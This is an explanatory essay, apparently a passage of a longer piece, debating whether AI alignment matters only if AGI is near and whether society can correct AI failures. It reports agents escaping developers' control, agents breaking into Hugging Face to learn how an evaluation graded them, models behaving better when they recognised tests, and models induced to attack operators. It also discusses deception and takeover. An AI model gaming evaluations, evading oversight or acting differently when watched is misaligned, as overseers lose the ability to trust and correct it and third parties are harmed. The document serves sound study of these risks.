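# Does AI alignment become urgent only if AGI is near, and can society correct AI's failures as they arise?

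## What is being argued about, and the terms

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when no one is checking. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. In today's chatbots and agents, misalignment is usually an annoyance and sometimes a security problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers worry far more about misalignment in AGI and whatever follows it, because a misaligned system that capable might do irreversible harm.

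People disagree about whether alignment is less urgent if AGI is further away. One common view is that alignment is urgent if AGI is a few years away, but that other problems deserve the money and attention more if it is many decades away. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a similar inference in November 2025 in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about a very early and possibly fatal AGI, had just moved his own estimate back to around 2030, and Marcus told his readers that they could "rest more easily". His larger complaint was that Washington and investors had built policy and spending around an AGI that was never imminent.

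It usually comes with the objection that society will correct course. Cars crashed and power plants failed, engineers found out why, and the next ones were safer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, seems to think about AI in roughly this way. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI #188*, Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that safety and alignment are engineering problems, and he therefore expects the AI companies to solve them. Zvi adds that Huang becomes a safety hawk if he supposes the companies can't, because in the chip business a product has to work every time.

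When AGI will arrive and whether society can correct its failures are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 may still trust engineers and regulators to fix what breaks, while someone who expects it in 2070 may think the one failure that matters will leave nobody able to fix it.

### The vocabulary

A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it; a fast takeoff lasts days to months, a slow one years or decades. An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems are better at improving AI, and each round takes less time than the one before. "Foom" is the extreme version, in which one initially small project outgrows the rest of the world. An intelligence explosion could happen without foom, for example if several large companies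 went through it side by side.

Course correction means noticing a failure, finding its cause and changing the system or the rules before the harm becomes irreversible. A company that suppresses an odd behaviour in its model without learning what caused it has not corrected course, and neither has a government that passes a sound law after the damage is permanent. A warning shot is a failure that causes limited harm and shows that a larger failure of the same kind is possible. Suppose an auditor finds that a bookkeeping agent moved a small sum without permission. The company loses little, but it learns something about what a more capable agent with wider access might do.

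The other terms are lengths of time. Lead time is the number of years people need, from the start of serious work, to find a solution to alignment and get it adopted. Adoption is included because a method published by one laboratory has no effect on its rivals' systems if they ignore it. Response time runs from the start of a failure until people have noticed it, attributed it and stopped it. A system that behaves well whenever someone is watching lengthens the response time because its failures take longer to discover. The window is the period in which a misaligned system could act before people are able to stop it. What the system can do in that period matters as much as how long it lasts, since a program that runs a data centre can do much more in an hour than one that can only draft emails.

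Preparation works if the lead time is shorter than the time left until AGI, assuming serious work starts now. If the lead time is longer, developers will have AGI before they know how to align it. Correction works if the response time is shorter than the time a failure takes to become irreversible. Given the lead time, the arrival date of AGI determines whether preparation can work, but it doesn't determine whether correction can.

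### Arrival date and speed of takeoff

Two invented futures make the difference plain. In one, AGI arrives in 2060 and takeoff lasts two weeks. In the other, AGI arrives in 2028 and takeoff lasts ten years. Suppose in both that the lead time for alignment is fifteen years and that people need a month to notice, attribute and stop a failure. (Nobody knows the true values. These only make the arithmetic concrete.)

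In the 2060 future, researchers have more than thirty years to prepare, counting from the end of 2026. They could put off serious work until 2045 and still finish. Once human-level AI exists, though, there is no time to react, so anything they had got wrong by 2060 would stay wrong. A month after the first failure, people would only just be finding the cause, and the system responsible would already have been far beyond them for two weeks.

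In the 2028 future, the fifteen-year preparation would have had to begin in 2013, so AGI arrives with alignment unsolved. But for the next decade AI is strong but not yet overwhelming, which leaves time for 120 one-month responses in succession. People could study any warning shots that occurred, legislatures could act, and alignment research could continue until 2038, though they might not use the time well.

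How long society has to prepare depends on when AGI arrives, and how long it has to react depends on how fast takeoff is, so neither forecast can replace the other. Professional AI forecasters estimate the two separately and sometimes revise them in opposite directions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group then estimated how long it would take to get from there to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, suspected that the group's model put the automated coder somewhat too early and made the takeoff somewhat too slow, so his own forecast had a later automated coder and a faster takeoff.

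Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, also has a separate question on how many months will pass between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In late October 2026 the pooled answer was 28 months, with a range from about eight months to nearly ten years. The arrival date of AGI and the length of the takeoff are related, because AI that speeds up AI research would bring AGI nearer and would probably shorten the takeoff as well.

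### How far forecasts of arrival diverge

Forecasters often disagree about dates because they have different events in mind. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of the forecasts of November 2026, says a timeline may mean the time until a system with given abilities exists, until it changes the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, or until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return may come well before or well after AGI, depending on takeoff.

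Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the shortest of the prominent forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance of AGI, by which they mean AI that could automate all white-collar work, before 2028. Their biggest single reason was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly thanks to its own AI.

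The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran from 20 April to 11 May, is at the other end. The institute's panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Metaculus falls in between. Its question on the first "general AI system" concerns a single piece of software that can do several things. One of them, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which repeats the criteria, is to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine.

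| Forecast | What has to exist | Condition | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists (median probability 80%) | Experts: median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters: median 2047 |
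| Metaculus, late October 2026 | One unified system that passes a set of tests | None | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |

Differences in definitions and conditions explain only part of the gap between 2028 and 2050, and a large disagreement about AI remains. The institute's definition is demanding, but the AI Futures Project sets a higher bar, top experts rather than the 90th percentile, and still expects AI to meet it decades sooner. The institute's limit on cost and its requirement that a majority of the panel agree do push its date back a little. However, the 2050 date is earlier than it would otherwise be because it leaves out the futures in which the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the two medians, a rough procedure, gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' even-odds date without that condition would be later. The AI Futures Project's dates assume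 that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecaster who expects governments or companies to hold AI back should add time to them.

Part of it may come from when people answered. The institute's panel finished six months before the November update, so it could not take METR's findings into account. AI was already approaching the panel's near-term forecasts during the survey. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders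 had slightly overestimated it.

That record is a reason to discount the late dates somewhat, but it doesn't establish the early ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It argues that on messy real work AI handles much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. Zvi takes the short forecasts seriously but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The METR estimate that changed so many people's views is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the share that METR credits to AI, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

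Metaculus users expect weak AGI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months later, which would be January 2030, ten months before they expect the first general AI system. Different people answered the different questions, and medians cannot simply be added together, but the mismatch is still a reason not to treat any of these dates as accurate to the month.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also change a great deal. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August and December 2030 by January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November he and his colleagues were writing about 2027. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the question Anthony (2020)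 opened, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was June 2033. A year later, the forecast date was two years and seven months earlier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said five to ten years in December 2025 and two to three years in the autumn of 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Anyone who judged the urgency of alignment by Kokotajlo's median would have considered it less urgent through 2025 and more urgent again in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, concludes that none of them is especially reliable and that their forecasts neither establish that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

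### The positions

Critics of urgent alignment work argue that it can wait unless very capable AI is close or will advance very fast, because otherwise people and institutions will fix AI's failures as they appear. Their main opponents argue that the decisive failure would leave people unable to correct it, so a solution has to exist before the first system that could cause it. Others argue that alignment is urgent even if AGI comes late or gradually, because a solution may take decades to find and adopt, and people who lose control slowly may never see a clear moment to step in.

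## The case for fixing problems as they appear

### Hanson's argument for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been sceptical of early work on AI risk since the 2000s, when he shared a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson starts from how technologies usually develop and describes a future in which many suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices. The systems improve gradually, no faster than customers can put them to use, and people deal with most problems as they appear.

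If AI develops like that, Hanson would put off most of the work because people will know more later and money they don't spend now will have grown. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 being set to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. In his view, those people would not have known where to begin, and founding an academic field to study these problems would have been silly. He thinks a field is worth building only shortly before anyone needs it.

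Hanson accepts that engineers sometimes anticipate failures that never happen. The designers of a nuclear plant ask what would happen if a pipe burst, a strut broke, or both, and they change the design accordingly. But they have a specific design to examine, and Hanson says that people almost never do this successfully for a system they can describe only in the abstract. Car engineers didn't need to anticipate every failure, because each crash is small and local, so they could wait for real crashes and study those. For now, he would keep perhaps a hundred people thinking about AI risk, or even ten, partly so that somebody can notice when it is time to do more. He also worries that if thousands of enthusiasts raise the alarm too early, the public will ignore a later alarm that is justified.

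This part of his case has weakened the most with time. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away and possibly several, which would make the comparison with the year 1000 reasonable. Most of the forecasts described above put it a few decades away at most, and some put it only a year or two away. Researchers can also now examine concrete systems, namely AI agents that write software and operate computers. Hanson's point about concrete designs has therefore become a reason to study how those agents fail, though it still counts against elaborate theories about systems whose design nobody knows.

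Money saved now can pay for more alignment work later. A donor who invests $1 million at 5% a year after inflation would have about $4.3 million in 30 years. Spending the $1 million on alignment today is therefore better only if each dollar achieves more than 4.3 times as much now as it would in 30 years, when researchers will also know which problems they face.

That is a high bar, but the figure overstates the benefit of waiting. If researchers' pay rises 2% a year faster than prices, the fund buys only 2.4 times as much of their time. The gain also depends on a long wait, since over three years the million grows to just $1.16 million. Nor can money always make up for lost years. If AGI is 30 years away and the work needs the fifteen-year lead time supposed earlier, the donor must start spending after fifteen years, when the fund has only doubled. The argument for saving is therefore good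 for a donor who is confident that AGI is far off, but nearly worthless for one who expects it by 2030.

### Firms, armies and coups

Hanson's other main argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. On his blog Overcoming Bias in August 2017, he compared AI systems with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals and, he says, smarter, yet people mostly keep them under control. Outsiders do this by suing them, buying from their competitors, shunning them or joining political coalitions against them, and rarely by approving each action in advance or understanding their motives in detail. These methods sometimes fail, as wars and revolutions show, but no organisation has destroyed the world so far. Hanson asks why the same methods shouldn't work on organisations that use AI, or on the AIs themselves.

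Hanson gives two examples in his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias. In the first, a taxi firm uses an AI for scheduling. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. In the second, an AI that runs a whole firm stops answering to the investors, or one that runs an army stops answering to the government. This is harder to correct, and Hanson accepts that the AI might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its supplies. But managers and generals have always been able to stage coups, and he thinks the usual precautions seem sufficient. He adds that a coup within a firm is mostly that firm's problem. Bystanders do have reason to worry about other people's cars, planes and nuclear plants, but they worry much less when the owners carry enough liability insurance to pay for any damage.

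The taxi example is convincing because the response time is short and a failed schedule harms nobody permanently. The army example is less convincing. A general who plans a coup needs the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom can refuse or expose the plan, while an AI that directs automated weapons might need far fewer. Hanson would presumably answer that other armies would have AI too, but that competition is a safeguard only as long as no single system gets far ahead of the rest.

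In his 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that in a foom lasting hours to months, law, competition, social norms and politics might be unable to restrain the AI, and safety would depend more on its initial design. If that might happen soon, he wrote, it could make sense for society at large to work on control now. He thought it unlikely because technical progress is rarely so uneven.

In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson considered a case where human-level AI arrives all at once, without warning, on average two centuries from now. That gives it about a half-percent chance of arriving each year, which he said is high enough that people had better do something. So his case for waiting depends much more on progress being gradual than on human-level AI being far off. He is puzzled that so many people who reject foom still want to work on AI risk urgently.

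Much of this resembles an older argument about technology in general. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with dangers once they appear). He argued that when people can't tell which of many possible dangers are real, they will waste most of what they spend on anticipation, whereas wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against whichever dangers appear. He objected to "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something until it has been shown to be safe, because people learn what is safe largely by trying things and making mistakes. This approach requires mistakes small enough for society to survive, as car crashes are, and the dispute about AI is largely over whether society would survive its worst failures.

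### Good engineering and early warnings

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, also sees little urgency, because he treats AI failures as an engineering problem. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he said that AIs will often do the wrong thing, mostly because people design them badly. His remedy is to design them well and build in safety features, as engineers do in every other field. He thought it was not especially hard to make an AI that can't stop people from switching it off.

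Davis allowed two cases in which people might not be able to rely on switching an AI off. Switching off an AI that runs the power grid could do too much harm if the grid stops too, and malicious people could build a machine without an off switch. He would also rule out some projects altogether. Building cheap robots that copy themselves would be as foolish as releasing rabbits in Australia, however unintelligent the robots were. He put the chance that autonomous AI will be one of humanity's major problems within 200 years at less than one in a hundred, partly because he doubts that great intelligence brings great power.

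"Design for failure" means adding safeguards in advance, as an engineer fits a relief valve before a boiler explodes, so it isn't quite the same advice as "wait for failure". Davis is arguing that ordinary engineering will be enough and that no special science of alignment is necessary. His first exception is serious, because companies and governments will often want AI most where switching it off would do harm. Davis said he would reconsider if certain kinds of AI system turned out to drift inherently towards purposes of their own.

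Alignment researcher Rohin Shah's optimism doesn't depend on AGI being far off. Summarising his 2019 interview with AI Impacts in the Alignment Newsletter, he put the chance of AGI within 20 years at roughly 50%. He also thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from people who prioritise the long-term future. He reasoned that researchers would see the problems in advance and solve them because nobody wants to build a misaligned AI. He was less worried than most about companies racing each other, since a little more power is not worth a slightly higher risk of extinction. He would worry more if AI were dangerous and the developers didn't agree that it was.

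Shah expected a gradual takeoff and said that several of his arguments become quite weak without one. He put the chance of doom at 70% if takeoff were discontinuous, though he stressed how unsure he was of that number. His overall risk estimate of 10% therefore implies that he gave a discontinuous takeoff a probability of at most about 14% (0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0.10). Someone who accepts all of his reasoning but thinks a discontinuous takeoff is as likely as not would have to put the risk at 35% or more.

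Shah also said where he expected pessimists to disagree. He believed that the people who build AI would solve the underlying problems, while others expect them to patch each symptom with a fix that fails on the next, more capable system. Only solving the problems would count as course correction. A 10% chance of existential catastrophe is also a poor reason for complacency, and Shah continued to do safety research.

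### AI as a normal technology

The most developed recent version of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy. They think this will take decades, because a new AI method has no effect on the world until somebody turns it into a product, people adopt it, and organisations rearrange themselves around it. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

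Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly repeating diagnoses that doctors had already made. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, but testing missed the fault, and hospitals found it by using the tool on patients.

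Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears of misalignment by arguing that an AI will have to perform reliably in less important decisions before anyone lets it take important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well in early tests and badly later, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect the system's internals, use other AIs to catch it, and rely on further defences such as financial controls and hardened infrastructure.

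Fixing problems as they appear depends on bad behaviour showing up while the stakes are still low. A robot that takes instructions too literally will show that fault in testing, but a system that can tell a test from real use may not, and then a record of good behaviour is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer this objection only if inspection and monitoring work well enough, which depends on the state of alignment and control research.

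Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that correction has sometimes gone badly. Social media companies neglected safety, competition made matters worse and regulators were slow, largely because it is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. When a vehicle crashes, people usually know what went wrong and whom to blame. They expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others to be like social media, so they advise governments to build resilience rather than simply wait for problems. They mean resilience in much the same sense as Wildavsky, and most of it has to be in place before the harm occurs. It includes early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks.

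They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because one leak or one shared flaw would expose everybody. But they admit that some policies they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control if their overall view of AI is wrong.

Both restated the view in 2026. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still spoke of decades rather than months or years. In a July talk at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. This condition is almost the same as Hanson's concession about foom.

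In September, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the case at greater length in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan say that control methods already known at the time would have prevented the break-in. They also say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable ones only if they invest enough in research, usable tools and changes to how AI companies run themselves. They are cautiously optimistic, provided that investment is made.

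This is quite different from "wait and see". Their 2025 essay held that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it and much less from developing it, which is why slow adoption seemed reassuring. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks won't protect them from a system that escapes during its developer's evaluation.

### The checkpoints argument

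A more popular version of the case skips the economics. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical paper, combine remarks like these into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention argument. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in virtually every domain, and it runs roughly as follows:

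1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes dangerous.
3. At any checkpoint they meet, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. Therefore people are able to prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at those points.

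Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint is much better than the others. The rest come after a superintelligence already exists, and they doubt that it would wait for people to hand things over. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and hack its way to weapons. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone reached for the switch, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would cause a disaster of its own. (Davis's first exception was a milder form of this.)

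The first checkpoint has problems too. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, but new abilities often surprise developers, who understand little about how their models work inside. Then everyone who could build it would have to decide not to. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to pause for six months, none did. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is right that people decide what gets built, but that it gives no compelling reason to make existential risk a lower priority.

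That verdict seems fair, though the paper treats the later checkpoints a little too quickly. It defines superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything, so its conclusion that people would lose to such a system follows largely from the definition. Much of the disagreement is about earlier systems, which may be strong enough to do harm but still weak enough to stop. The evidence about cooperation has also changed. AI as Normal Technology notes that by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", so the refusals of 2023 don't settle what companies would do in future.

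The weak step is the one from premise 3 to the conclusion. People can miss opportunities, and having several checkpoints helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If each of five checkpoints independently had a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system, the system would get past all five about 3% of the time. But if people miss the danger because the system is hiding it, they will probably miss it at every checkpoint, so five checkpoints would not be much better than one.

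### Liability when nobody can pay

Hanson relies on liability insurance to protect bystanders, and they do need protection. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's evaluation. Liability suits his general approach because it doesn't require regulators to predict how AI will fail. A company that expects to pay for any damage it causes has a reason to find the dangers itself.

Liability deters a company too little when the damage is more than it can pay. Suppose a project has a 0.2% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so a $500 million precaution that removes the risk is worth it for society. But if the company and its insurers could pay no more than $50 billion, their expected loss is only $100 million, and they would save money by skipping the precaution. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point with an AI that kills a million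 people. The claims would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm, including extinction, after which nobody would be left to sue.

Nuclear power, one of Hanson's own examples, doesn't fit his argument very well. According to *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to carry insurance up to a limit and capped their liability there. The public bears the risk of anything larger. So in the one industry on Hanson's list where an accident could plausibly bankrupt the owner, the United States combined capped liability with heavy regulation instead of relying on full liability to ensure safety.

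Hanson later offered a remedy of his own in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. For every AI that escapes control and kills everyone, he reasons, there should be many near misses, in which an AI tries to hide its plans and fails, or breaks free but can't do much. So the law should punish near misses, and more severely the nearer they come. He proposes strict liability, which means that the owner pays even if nobody was careless, together with compulsory insurance and extra damages according to a formula:

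D = (M + H) × F^N

Under Hanson's proposed liability rule, the owner of an AI system that causes harm would owe D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose M (above zero) and F (above one). N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had negligent monitors, underwent a great change in its values, fought its owners for control, or stole from others. If H is $10 million, M is $1 million and F is 2, the owner owes $11 million with none of the signs, $176 million with four, and about $2.8 billion with all eight. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Hanson on most of this question, said he could see such a regime helping if countries enforced it worldwide.

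Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, reaches a similar proposal by a different calculation. In his example, an AI running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Weil would have the company pay a further $2 billion in punitive damages, $20 million to each victim, because no court could collect if the catastrophe happened. That award is 200 times the ordinary damages. American courts have been reluctant to allow such multiples and normally require malice or recklessness, so Weil would like legislatures to change the rules early. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American liability law and insurance, also recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and wider punitive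 damages for catastrophes that nobody can insure.

Compulsory insurance could restrict AI development a good deal. A reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, first interprets his plan as close to a total ban on AGI, but then favors it over a ban or a pause. It suggests that the most ambitious laboratories insure themselves against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Insurers would then have to study the risks before agreeing to cover them.

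These proposals improve Hanson's original case considerably, but they also change it by requiring action before serious failures occur. Companies will take precautions only if they expect to pay for failures, so lawmakers have to write the rules in advance, and somebody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil points out that regulators would have to make the same estimate with less evidence, since a jury has one real failure to examine.

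Weil says his scheme would work badly if warning shots are unlikely, because a company that expects no near misses has no reason to expect punitive damages. It would also work badly if the cheapest ways to prevent small harms do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem. But his own clinical-trial case is a warning shot only because the AI pursued a modest goal and people found out. As he observes, the harm could have been far greater if the AI had concealed its misalignment until it could do more. In that case, no earlier lawsuit would have made anyone careful.

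## The case that the decisive failure cannot be corrected

Lawsuits and redesigns come after a failure, so they depend on people who survived it and can still act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* is about failures that leave no such people. It defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error, because these happened many times and humanity survived them all. Nobody can learn to manage existential catastrophes that way, so Bostrom called the reactive approach (see what happens, limit the damage, learn from it) "unworkable" for them. He wanted people to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them.

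This follows almost directly from his definition, so the question is whether an AI failure could be a catastrophe of that kind. Bostrom thought it could, and listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might go extinct. He also discussed the first atomic bomb test, before which some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists couldn't safely find out by experiment, so they had to rely on calculation. They could do this because they had a good theory of the reactions involved, and with that much understanding a single attempt can be enough.

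### The one-attempt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that AI developers are in that position without a comparable theory. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay, that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the point. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, quotes the main passage in his review of the book. It divides AI development into a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and an "after", when it would succeed if it tried. In steps, the argument is:

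1. Developers can safely test an alignment method only on systems too weak to win a conflict with people.
2. The method must then work on a system that could win.
3. That system differs from the tested ones in ways that affect whether the method works.
4. If the method fails at that point, nobody will be left who can find out why and try again.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. The simplest reason to believe it is that a weak AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a more powerful AI would behave if it could succeed. That would be true even if developers had built both systems the same way. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky but has a similar worry. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes him as writing that problems seem particularly likely when AI goes from less powerful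 than humans to more powerful, because it can then do so much more, including hiding what it does.

As Adler points out, Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that superintelligence will arrive soon or that alignment is impossible. They believe people would solve it, as people have solved other scientific problems, if they could fail enough times first.

### Testing short of the real conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can shake a Mars lander, freeze it and run its software through simulated landings, but these tests only approximate the real conditions, and engineers may not know which omissions matter until the lander enters the Martian atmosphere. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the jolt of the legs unfolding made the software register a touchdown and shut off the engines while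 the lander was still well above the ground.

In some ways AI is harder than landing a spacecraft on another planet. A space agency that loses a lander can build another for a few hundred million dollars, but a decisive AI failure might leave no chance to try again. Rocket engineers can also calculate a great deal about a planet no lander has reached, whereas AI developers can't yet calculate what goals a more capable model will have. Tests may also be less reliable for AI, because a model might behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which a lander in a vacuum chamber can't do.

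Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that the book describes accidents with spacecraft and nuclear reactors but never mentions the ones that worked. This is a fair complaint. Some probes succeed on the first attempt, so untested conditions don't make failure certain. But those successes came from a mature field that had learned from decades of earlier missions, and Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is closer to alchemy.

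### Warnings that didn't help

Signs of trouble before the decisive failure may not be enough for developers to prevent it. The book's online supplement illustrates this in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* with the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its maker, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and told critics that these would reveal any weakness in time. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring was not enough because a hull can fail in milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company made a few more deep dives without incident, but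 on 18 June 2023 the *Titan* imploded and killed everyone aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use without a theory of which readings are dangerous. The story only partly supports this. Lochridge had predicted the problem, and outside experts had written to the company with their own concerns, so some people knew enough to stop the dives. But the person in charge could ignore them, which was at least as much of a problem as the lack of a theory. This is hardly more reassuring for AI, since a laboratory could have both problems.

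Warnings from AI are also harder to interpret than a change in hull strain. In controlled experiments, researchers have sometimes induced models to try to kill their operators. The supplement concedes that nobody can tell how much of this is strategic thinking and how much is role-play, in which the model acts as it thinks an AI is supposed to act. A developer who dismisses each such result as role-play might be right most of the time. (A later section considers what makes a warning shot clear enough to act on.)

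The warnings may also disappear while the underlying problem remains. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models behaved better when they recognised a test. The researchers could change how often a model acted covertly by changing its written reasoning about whether it was in a test, so recognition was at least part of the cause. Anthropic found something similar in one of its own models, which misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

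These results show that a model can look safer in tests than it is, and that developers can't assume the difference is small. They don't show that any model is waiting for a chance to seize power. A model might behave well in tests only because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

### How trial and error breaks down

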